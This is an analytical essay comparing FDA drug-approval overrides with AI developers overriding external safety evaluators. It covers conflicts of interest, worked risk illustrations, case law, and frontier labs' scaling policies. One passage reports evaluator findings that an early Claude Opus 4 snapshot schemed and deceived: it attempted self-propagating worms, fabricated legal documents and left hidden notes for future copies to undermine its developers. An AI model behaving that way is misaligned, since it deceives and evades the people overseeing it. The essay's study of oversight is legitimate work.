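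The override that most damaged the FDA's reputation was its 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm). The agency's advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against the drug because of doubts about its effectiveness and safety. The FDA argued that the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. A congressional inquiry later found that the review was "atypical" and that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the drug's sponsor (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*).

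People can still disagree about whether the approval was scientifically wrong, because accelerated approval allows for some uncertainty. The collaboration does more to weaken the argument that the FDA is independent of drug sponsors. Agency staff who work closely with a company to build the case for its drug may find it hard to judge that case impartially.

### Fees, blame and politics

Critics who doubt the FDA's neutrality point first to its funding. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that cover part of the cost of reviewing their products, and the agency has reviewed drugs under deadlines. A sponsor owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, but critics worry that a regulator that relies on an industry for its budget will come to share the industry's priorities, above all speed.

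Forrest and colleagues found only 15 empirical studies of influences on FDA approvals other than trial data, eight of them from two research programmes. The studies of user fees disagree about why reviews got faster. Olson estimated that the fees cut average review times by 34%, even after allowing for the extra staff they funded. Olson also raised the possibility of capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees. Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues attributed the faster reviews to the extra staff, whoever paid for them, and found no sign that larger or more politically active firms gained more than others.

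Carpenter's group also found that approvals bunch up just before the review deadlines, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious warnings or a safety withdrawal later. This is the most troubling result, and it is evidence about the quality of decisions, whereas most of the 15 studies measured only their speed. It suggests that reviewers in a hurry miss things. But it counts against the deadlines more than the fees, since a taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines would probably have the same problem.

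Fear of blame can also bias the agency in either direction. Carpenter argues that the FDA guards its reputation and is especially cautious where approving a harmful drug would damage it badly. But his earlier work found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient groups and heavy media coverage. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy after a negative committee vote and strong lobbying by patients. The director of the drug center overruled her own scientific reviewers, and Forrest and colleagues note that she had expressed concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances, which is very close to the thinking one would expect inside the company.

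The most serious current charge against the FDA's neutrality is political direction. *Tummino v. Torti* documented White House pressure to keep Plan B behind the counter, but that case concerned a few officials and one drug, while the recent upheaval has affected the whole agency. Marty Makary resigned as Commissioner in May 2026 after scientific disputes, firings and leaks about internal dysfunction, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and friend of Donald Trump Jr., replaced him as acting Commissioner. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton to the permanent post but withdrew her name in November, when Republican support in the Senate seemed to be weakening.

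On 30 November the administration named Sara Brenner acting Commissioner. She had advised the White House and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services. In April 2025, as a senior FDA official, she told vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on a COVID-19 shot, which the agency approved the next month with new restrictions. She also helped oversee a programme that sped up the approval of drugs the administration favoured. Acting heads can typically serve for only about seven months, but some analysts now expect no permanent Commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

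The drug center has been just as unstable. By April 2026 it was on its fifth head in 16 months, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. More than half of the FDA's senior leaders had left within about a year, and many took jobs at drug companies such as Eli Lilly and Pfizer. An official who hopes for a job like that has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, even if they aren't paid for any particular approval.

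The advisers may not be neutral either. In July 2026 a committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or worked. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) describes the vote as a victory for Kennedy's agenda. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting. If those concerns were justified, an FDA official who rejected the committee's advice would be the more neutral party. The right to override protects against a captured panel as well as a mistaken one, and a developer could fairly say the same of overriding an evaluator with its own agenda.

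### Pressure on an agency and ownership of the profits

FDA officials work under pressure from companies, patients and politicians, and they sometimes give way. The contrast is therefore not simply between a neutral FDA that overrides its advisers on the merits and a greedy developer that overrides its evaluator for money. But being pressured over a decision is different from profiting from it, and the camizestrant case shows how.

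AstraZeneca thinks camizestrant could bring in more than $5 billion a year, according to Free Press Journal's *AstraZeneca’s Breast Cancer Drug Etcamah Gets US FDA Approval*, though analysts expect less than half of that by 2032. None of that money goes to the officials who approved the drug, and their salaries would have been the same if they had refused. When a developer's executives override an external evaluator, their own company keeps the revenue from the model, so they have a financial interest in the decision even if nobody pressures them.

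The pressures on the FDA also change from case to case. Patients' groups push for approval, while past scandals make the agency warier of granting it. One White House wanted Plan B held back, and another wanted the drugs it favoured approved quickly. A developer's commercial interest nearly always favours continuing. The developer may have other reasons to stop, such as fear of lawsuits or of a disaster, but it has no commercial reason to pause a model that its evaluator has just cleared. Almost all of its overrides are therefore likely to be decisions to continue. In the first year after a panel's vote on a new drug, the FDA's overrides went both ways, more often towards caution.

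Pressure on the FDA is also easier to reduce than a company's interest in its own profits. Congress could pay for drug reviews out of taxes, or make officials wait longer before they join a drug company. The FDA can reassign a case from an official with a conflict of interest to a colleague. A company can't remove its conflict this way, because any executive it assigned to the decision would work for the same shareholders. The only real remedy is to give the decision, or at least the power to review it, to someone outside the company.

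The strength of the contrast between the FDA and an AI developer depends on what the developer is using the FDA to justify. The FDA's record gives some support to letting a body with no financial stake override its experts, provided that people can see when it does so. That condition has become harder to meet since 2025 because the FDA holds fewer public meetings, which leaves outsiders with less to compare its decisions against. If political appointees settle a case before the reviewers finish, the official who signs the decision adds little independent judgment and differs from a developer's executive almost only in having no financial stake.

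The FDA's record gives much less support to a developer that wants to reject an evaluator's ruling to pause. If an agency that earns nothing from a product is often slow to restrict it when its advisers ask, a company that depends on the product for revenue will probably be slower. Moving the decision to a neutral body would remove the profit motive but would not by itself end the delay.

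## What a stake in the outcome changes

After the advisory committee voted against camizestrant, AstraZeneca had to wait for the FDA's decision. If the company could have convened the panel and then decided for itself whether to sell the drug, few people would have called that FDA-style regulation, however expert the panel. An AI developer that overrides its external evaluator is in much the same position, because it has both the sponsor's financial interest in going ahead and the agency's power to decide.

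A US criminal statute bars federal officials from taking part in a matter that will affect their own finances, as the Office of Government Ethics summarises in *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). It covers recommendations and advice as well as final decisions, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The FDA has a stricter rule for its own staff, described in its *Fact Sheet* on prohibited interests: employees, their spouses and their minor children may not own stock in a company that makes a tenth or more of its sales from products the agency regulates. An official with AstraZeneca shares would therefore have been barred from working on camizestrant, whereas executives at an AI developer usually own part of the company whose model they are judging.

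### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that continuing to train an AI model brings the public 5 units of benefit and has a probability p of causing 1,000 units of harm. Pausing brings no benefit and no risk. The public, which here includes the developer, gains on average from continuing as long as 1,000p is less than 5, so training should pause when p exceeds 0.5%.

The developer gets 4 of the 5 units of benefit, through revenue and a lead over its rivals. If the harm occurs, the developer bears a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost business. It gains on average from continuing as long as 100p is less than 4, so it pauses only when p exceeds 4%.

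Now suppose the evaluator correctly finds that p is 1%, twice the level at which the public should pause.

| If training continues at p = 1% | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| Public as a whole | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The developer has a net gain from overriding the finding, but everyone else loses more than the developer gains. The same is true at any risk between 0.5% and 4%.

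This can happen without anyone lying. The executives might accept the 1% figure and sincerely conclude that continuing is right for the company they are paid to run. Or they might never make that calculation, and give the reassuring reading of an ambiguous test more weight than it deserves. The second error is harder to catch because the executives don't know they are making it.

The developer's limit is eight times the public's because the developer takes 80% of the benefit and bears 10% of the harm. If the two shares were equal, the limits would be the same. A developer whose share of the harm was larger than its share of the benefit would be too cautious. For example, if continuing were worth 100 to the public and still 4 to the developer, the public should accept a risk of up to 10%, but the developer would accept only up to 4%.

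Even if AI's benefits spread far beyond the companies that build it, only the benefits a pause would take away count here, and the developer probably has a large share of those. During a pause, customers can use a rival's model, so the public may lose little while the developer loses its market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. This may not hold if the developer's model is so far ahead that customers have no good substitute.

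Most of the harm would probably fall on other people. The same report describes a market failure in which companies have too little incentive to reduce risks to third parties, especially when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers keep the private gains from frontier AI but do not factor the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions about release and scaling. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model of cyber risk, in which a firm that does not bear the full cost of a breach may deploy more AI than is best for society. These arguments are theoretical, and the tenth in the illustration is still a guess.

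### What outsiders can infer from an override

A developer that overrides an evaluator will probably say that it has better evidence and that the tests overstated the risk, and it may be right. But if the developer would continue at any risk below 4%, outsiders can infer from its decision only that it estimates the risk to be below 4%, when they need to know whether the risk is below 0.5%.

Two developers could receive the same adverse ruling. One has records showing that a fault in the tests inflated the scores and that the real risk is 0.2%. The other privately agrees with the evaluator's estimate of 1%. Both continue training, and both can publish the same paragraph about the limits of current testing. Publishing the evidence would help, but each developer chooses which evidence to publish and may have legitimate reasons to keep some secret.

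An override by someone with no share of the profits would be more informative. If that person's limit were the same as the public's, the override would mean they put the risk below 0.5%. FDA officials only approximate such a person because of the pressures on them, but they do not earn more by approving a drug. A developer's decision would also be informative if it went against the developer's interest. If a developer paused a model that its evaluator had cleared, outsiders would have good reason to think something was wrong.

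### An insurer that judges its own claims

The US Supreme Court considered a similar combination of roles in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008, reproduced on FindLaw). MetLife ran a disability insurance plan for Sears employees. It both decided which claims were valid and paid those claims with its own money.

Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a heart condition, received disability benefits from MetLife for 24 months because she could not do her own job. MetLife sent her to a law firm that helped her apply for federal disability payments. In 2002 a federal administrative judge found that she could not do any job that existed in significant numbers in the economy. Three-quarters of her backdated federal payments went to MetLife. After the 24 months, Glenn had to meet a test much like the federal one to keep her Sears benefits, and MetLife now found that she could work full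 time sitting down.

MetLife had thus saved money by disregarding an outside body's finding on nearly the same question. The Supreme Court held that MetLife's two roles created a conflict of interest, and that judges must weigh such a conflict when deciding whether an insurer has abused its discretion. It upheld an appeals court's decision to set aside the denial of benefits. That court had given the conflict some weight but relied more on how MetLife handled the evidence. MetLife had not reconciled its conclusion with the federal finding, had emphasised a medical report that favoured denial, and had not given its own experts all the reports from her doctors.

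The rule is fairly mild. Judges still defer to an insurer with a conflict, and the Court declined to create a special burden of proof. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that a conflict can decide a case when other considerations are closely balanced. The conflict matters more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the insurer separates its claims staff from people concerned with its finances or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. An AI developer could adopt both safeguards, but separating the staff would achieve little if the chief executive had the last word, as seems likely when a company is deciding whether to halt an expensive training run.

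The justices disagreed about whether a conflict should count when nobody has shown that it influenced the decision. Chief Justice John Roberts would have considered it only if there was evidence that it had. Justice Antonin Scalia took a similar view in dissent, arguing that a reasonable decision is reasonable whether or not the person making it has a conflict. He thought that if courts treated conflicted trustees more harshly, trustees would choose the option that looked less selfish even when the other was better for their beneficiaries.

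Scalia's argument works well for a single decision that a judge can assess on its merits, but less well for a series of decisions made under great uncertainty. If competent people could put the risk from an AI model anywhere between 0.3% and 3%, a developer could choose a figure near the bottom every time, which would bias the series even though each estimate was defensible. Requiring proof of motive would rarely help, because outsiders seldom see how a company reached its decision. In the Plan B case, the political pressure came to light only when FDA officials testified under oath.

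Glenn also had rights that people at risk from an AI model mostly lack. The federal law on employee benefits required MetLife to handle claims solely in the interests of the plan's members and allowed her to sue. An AI developer has no comparable general duty to everyone its model might harm.

### How Delaware treats conflicted directors

Company law in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, can require much more of a decision-maker with a stake in the outcome. *In re Trados*, a 2013 Delaware court opinion, explains the standards that judges apply to directors' decisions. Judges normally use the business judgment rule, which means they presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and ask only whether the decision was rational. They apply an intermediate standard in situations such as hostile takeovers, where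 directors may be tempted to protect their own jobs.

If most of the directors have a conflict or lack independence, the court applies the entire fairness standard, which requires the directors to prove that they dealt fairly and that the price was fair. In *Trados*, the directors had sold the company in a deal that paid the preferred stockholders about $52 million and the common stockholders nothing. The court found that six of the seven directors had a conflict or lacked independence. One had personally received $2.34 million, and three had duties to venture capital funds that held preferred stock. This did not necessarily mean that they had done anything wrong, but "not even an honest belief" that the deal was fair would be enough to meet the standard. By the same reasoning, a developer's sincerity would not be enough to justify an override.

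Delaware has since relaxed its rules for controlling stockholders, owners with enough power to direct a company, as the Delaware Supreme Court describes in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). Under a 2024 ruling, a controlling stockholder who received a special benefit from a deal with the company could obtain business judgment review only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the remaining stockholders approved the deal. Either approval alone only shifted the burden of proof to the person challenging the deal.

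In March 2025 the Delaware General Assembly reversed that rule with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025). Either approval is now enough to protect most such deals from claims that the directors or the controlling stockholder breached their duties. That protection still requires both when the controlling stockholder takes the company private. Without the required approval, the deal must be fair. The court upheld the law in February 2026, in a case about an energy company's purchase of a wind-project asset from its majority owner. A committee had approved the purchase, but the other stockholders had not voted on it.

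The amendments made it easier to avoid a fairness review, but someone without a stake in the deal still has to approve it. The greater weakness is that the company's board decides which directors count as disinterested. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. When an AI developer picks its own evaluator, there is similar reason to doubt that the evaluator is independent.

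Delaware's rules would probably not help the public challenge an override, because they protect a company and its stockholders. Under the 2025 law, a director's "material interest" does not include a benefit that stockholders share generally. A board that continued training to raise profits for all stockholders would therefore have no conflict under that definition, and a court would probably apply the business judgment rule. This gives stockholders more protection against a self-interested director than the public has against a self-interested company. The case for extending the principle to AI thresholds is that profit can distort a developer's judgment about public safety just as it can distort a director's judgment about a fair price.

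### When the developer knows more

A developer could accept all this and still say that it understands its model better than any evaluator does, and it may have results the evaluator has never seen. Whether this justifies an override depends on what the extra information shows.

Suppose the evaluator can establish only that the risk averages 1%, while the developer knows the particular model's risk. In the first version, the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. In the second, it is 0.1% nine times out of ten and 9.1% the other time. The table shows the average result for the public under three ways of deciding.

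| What the developer can tell apart | Developer obeys the evaluator | Developer decides | Neutral body decides with the developer's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1.9%, equally likely | 0 | −5 | +2 |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) and 9.1% (one in ten) | 0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |

In the first version, the developer continues when the risk is 0.1%, which is right, but it also continues when the risk is 1.9%, because that is still below its own limit of 4%. The public does as badly as if the developer had known nothing extra. In the second version, the developer continues when the risk is 0.1% and stops when it is 9.1%. The public does much better than it would if the developer always obeyed the evaluator.

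The objection is therefore partly right. An override can help when the developer's evidence separates safe models from ones so dangerous that even the developer would stop. It does not help when the evidence separates low risks from moderate ones, because the developer's interest and the public's diverge there. A neutral body with the same evidence does at least as well in both cases, so the developer's knowledge is a reason to let it submit evidence, and only sometimes a reason to let it decide. This assumes the neutral body receives all the evidence and can understand it. If the developer shows only the favourable results, the body may make the same mistakes.

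Research on the FDA's advisers has also had difficulty separating expertise from interest. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) observes that advisers with industry ties may also have more expertise, and tries to estimate each adviser's skill separately from any bias. A George Mason University study, quoted by the trade publication Policy & Medicine, found that the decisions of committees with conflicts of interest surprised investors less often. The study suggested that these committees might have more expertise, but investors could also have learned to predict a consistent bias. Either way, an FDA adviser with industry ties has one vote on a panel that the agency can overrule, while a developer that can override its evaluator has the final say.

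### Sharing the harm

Developers also have something to lose if they are wrong. In the illustration, though, the developer would have to bear 800 of the 1,000 units of harm before its limit fell to the public's 0.5%. Few companies could pay for most of a catastrophe. If everything the developer owns is worth 100 units, it can lose no more than that, so its limit stays at 4% even if the harm rises to 10,000 units, while the public's limit falls to 0.05%. The two limits are furthest apart for the worst harms, which are the main reason to have pause thresholds.

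Executives could also die in a catastrophe, and the value they place on their own lives isn't limited by the company's assets. An executive who believed there was a 1% chance of this might well pause even if doing so hurt the company financially. This is a reason to expect some restraint when the danger would reach everyone, but it is less reassuring about dangers that would spare the executives, such as a cyberattack on hospitals they don't use.

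Competition can weaken even this restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. In the model, a catastrophe harms the leading company and its rival equally, whichever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when the companies compare racing with waiting, and it doesn't affect when they deploy.

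Something similar happens in the illustration if a rival will run the same risk anyway. By pausing, the developer would then give up its gain of 4 and still avoid none of the harm. The public would also get little from a pause by one company, so the developer could fairly cite the rival as a reason to continue. But it would be admitting that the evaluator might be right about the risk. The argument also supports applying pause thresholds to every developer at once, since a pause that covered the rival too would reduce the harm.

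### A reputation to protect

A developer might also hesitate to override an evaluator because customers would abandon a company that caused a disaster. In *Glenn*, the Supreme Court considered a similar argument, that an insurer that decides claims badly may lose business. The Court replied that an employer choosing an insurer is buying coverage for other people, and may care more about low rates than accurate decisions. AI customers have an even weaker reason to punish a developer for an override, because many of the people a dangerous model might harm have no connection with them.

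Pollution offers some evidence, since its victims are often not the polluter's customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they lost in legal penalties, so damage to their reputations seems to have added little. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

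An AI disaster would probably attract far more attention than a typical pollution case, so it could damage a developer's reputation much more. In the illustration, the developer's loss from that damage would have to reach 700, on top of the 100 it already stands to lose, to bring its limit down to the public's. Concern for its reputation could also discourage the override itself, before any harm occurs, but only if people would find out about it.

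### Biased evaluators

Outside evaluators can have interests of their own, and votes by the FDA's advisers provide some evidence of how much these matter. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed votes by 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor had odds of voting in its favour about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. Members who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor had odds about five times those of members with no ties. If members without ties had a 50% chance of favouring the sponsor, the chances for these two groups would be 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias.

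*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015), however, reports on a paper that argued conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. Both findings could be right, because a few biased members often won't change a panel's majority. This is less reassuring for AI, where a single organisation might make a threshold ruling. An evaluator that depends on one developer for its income would be in much the same position as the advisers who worked only for the sponsor.

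Financial ties are not always obvious, either. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to the conflicts of panel members from advocacy groups funded by drug companies than to those of the scientists.

An evaluator could also be too cautious, particularly if people would blame it for a disaster but give it no credit for a useful model. In the illustration, an evaluator that demanded a pause at a risk of 0.3% would leave the public worse off by 2. Even if there were no risk, the loss from a pause would be only 5. A developer that continued at a risk of 3% would leave the public worse off by 25. The difference would shrink if the developer bore more of the harm.

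Nearly all of a developer's overrides would be decisions to continue, so they can correct an evaluator that is too cautious but not one that is too lenient. If an evaluator erred equally often in both directions, overrides would remove some unnecessary pauses but leave the missed dangers in place. An independent reviewer could correct both kinds of mistake if it examined favourable rulings as well as adverse ones.

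## What happens today when an outside evaluator objects

An outside evaluator that objects to a model at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind can't block the model. The evaluator can publish the objection, usually on terms the developer has agreed to, and the developer's leaders decide how to respond. No evaluator has yet issued a formal threshold ruling, so no developer has overridden one. A few disputes since 2025 are similar enough to suggest how an override might go.

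### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund note that such frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, some of which can hold a developer to what it publishes.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose and whether their benefits justify those dangers. In-house experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models.

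The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with its rivals, such as the argument that its model adds little danger because a competitor's model is just as dangerous. Commercial pressure would make that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require a second opinion. The trust's independence is limited, however, because Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus.

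Anthropic sends outside evaluators the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the executives may already have made their decision. Anthropic hopes to hold the outside review before the board's, and may later require this. The evaluators comment on the evidence and the reasoning, record any disagreements and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the policy does not require Anthropic to answer them.

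Anthropic also largely controls when a review has to happen. The policy requires one only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to assess the risk. If an evaluator thought a model was over the threshold but Anthropic disagreed, the policy would not require a review. The trust can partly fill this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review and has had to approve the choice of evaluators, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history.

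The same executives propose changes to the thresholds, which the board approves after consulting the trust. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the new wording, a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic said the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. That argument is reasonable, but the change did not require any outsider's agreement. A drug company can't redefine what counts as a safe drug while the FDA is reviewing its application.

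### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also keeps the decision inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject it. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, so an outside objection can reach the final decision-maker as part of the evidence the group reviews.

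The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, oversees this process, and the board can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware reinforce the committee's power to halt a release. This is a more definite check on the chief executive than Anthropic's usual procedure, but an evaluator cannot make the directors consider its objection.

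Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) works in a similar way. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, and internal governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve it. Outside experts can contribute but have no vote.

At all three companies, the people being advised and most of their advisers work for the company, which in the FDA's terms is the sponsor.

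### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Until Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, a ruling that one of its models had crossed a threshold could have led the company to pause. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its main reason for the change. The danger to society depends on every developer, not only the most careful one. If one company paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

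The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model over the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, in which case Anthropic would delay until it matched their standard. The company judges whether either condition holds, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell. It can also pause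 in other circumstances but has not promised to.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. Because a developer can revise its own policy, it can escape an unwelcome ruling either by rejecting the finding or by accepting it and changing what the policy requires in response.

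The change still draws criticism. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included it in a list of decisions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

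The argument about rivals is a serious argument against a company pausing alone, but it has no bearing on who should judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic accepts outside judges in principle, provided that its competitors face them too. It suggests in its own policy that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

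### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

The closest an outside evaluator has come to saying "do not release this" was in May 2025. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, saved partway through development. Anthropic published the findings in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the release.

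Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at very high rates when deception would help it achieve its goal. The snapshot tried to write self-propagating computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

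The findings largely matched Anthropic's own observations of the snapshot, and it did not dispute them. It attributed them mostly to a known fault that made the snapshot too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt (the text that sets up a model's task). Anthropic had since worked to correct this fault, and it released a later version of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated Apollo's exact tests on newer snapshots. Its staff had tried variants of a few of them and run their own tests that resembled Apollo's scenarios. On that basis, the company was confident that the final model no longer stood out from other released models for this kind of deception.

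Anthropic did not clearly override Apollo. Apollo's advice concerned a version that Anthropic did not release to the public, and Apollo was not ruling on a pause threshold. Anthropic also changed the model, which was a reasonable response to the warning. But the company that wanted to release the model also decided that the objection no longer applied. The FDA often does something similar when it approves a drug after a negative vote without returning to the committee, but the FDA, not the drug's sponsor, decides whether the new evidence is sufficient. Apollo could have determined whether its objection still applied by running its original tests on the final version.

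Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice that embarrassed it. Without the system card, the public might never have learned that an evaluator had objected.

### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has since had two disagreements with Anthropic over automated AI research. If AI systems could do most of the work of improving AI, every other danger from AI might arrive much sooner.

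The first disagreement concerned Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic determined that the model did not cross its threshold for AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Its Risk Report that month argued that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

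In a review published in May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

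METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. But evidence that emerged after the release led it to agree that the risk was very low. This included METR's own tests and the absence of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and explained how the two reviews differed.

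As far as METR could tell, Anthropic had therefore reached the right conclusion with an inadequate argument. METR did not ask Anthropic to withdraw the model, so there was nothing to override. The timing is more worrying, because the model had been on sale for about three months when METR published its objection. If the conclusion had also been wrong, the review would have arrived too late to prevent the release.

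### A threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed

The second disagreement was about the threshold. Anthropic's policy treats it as met if the company's models could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. To meet the second test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. Suppose that in a normal year, developers triple the computing power they use for training and make their training methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Twice the normal rate would then mean two years of such gains in one, or an 81-fold gain.

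Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two but included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

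In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This is the closest an outside evaluator has come to a threshold ruling against a developer, though it is still some way short of one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

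On the same day, METR published a broader study estimating that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, with AI itself probably responsible for most of the acceleration. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, as writing that the threshold looked "already crossed".

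Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

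METR may not have changed Anthropic's mind, since an earlier version of the filing, from 2 November, already included a warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Either way, Anthropic ended up close to METR's position without either overriding the other.

Anthropic's determination did not trigger an automatic pause. At this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, more thorough tests of its models' behaviour and safeguards, and published reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside party. A delay would follow only if one of the two conditions about competitors applied. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. The episode gives little indication of how the company would respond to a finding that required it to stop, because agreeing with this one committed it to much less.

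### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

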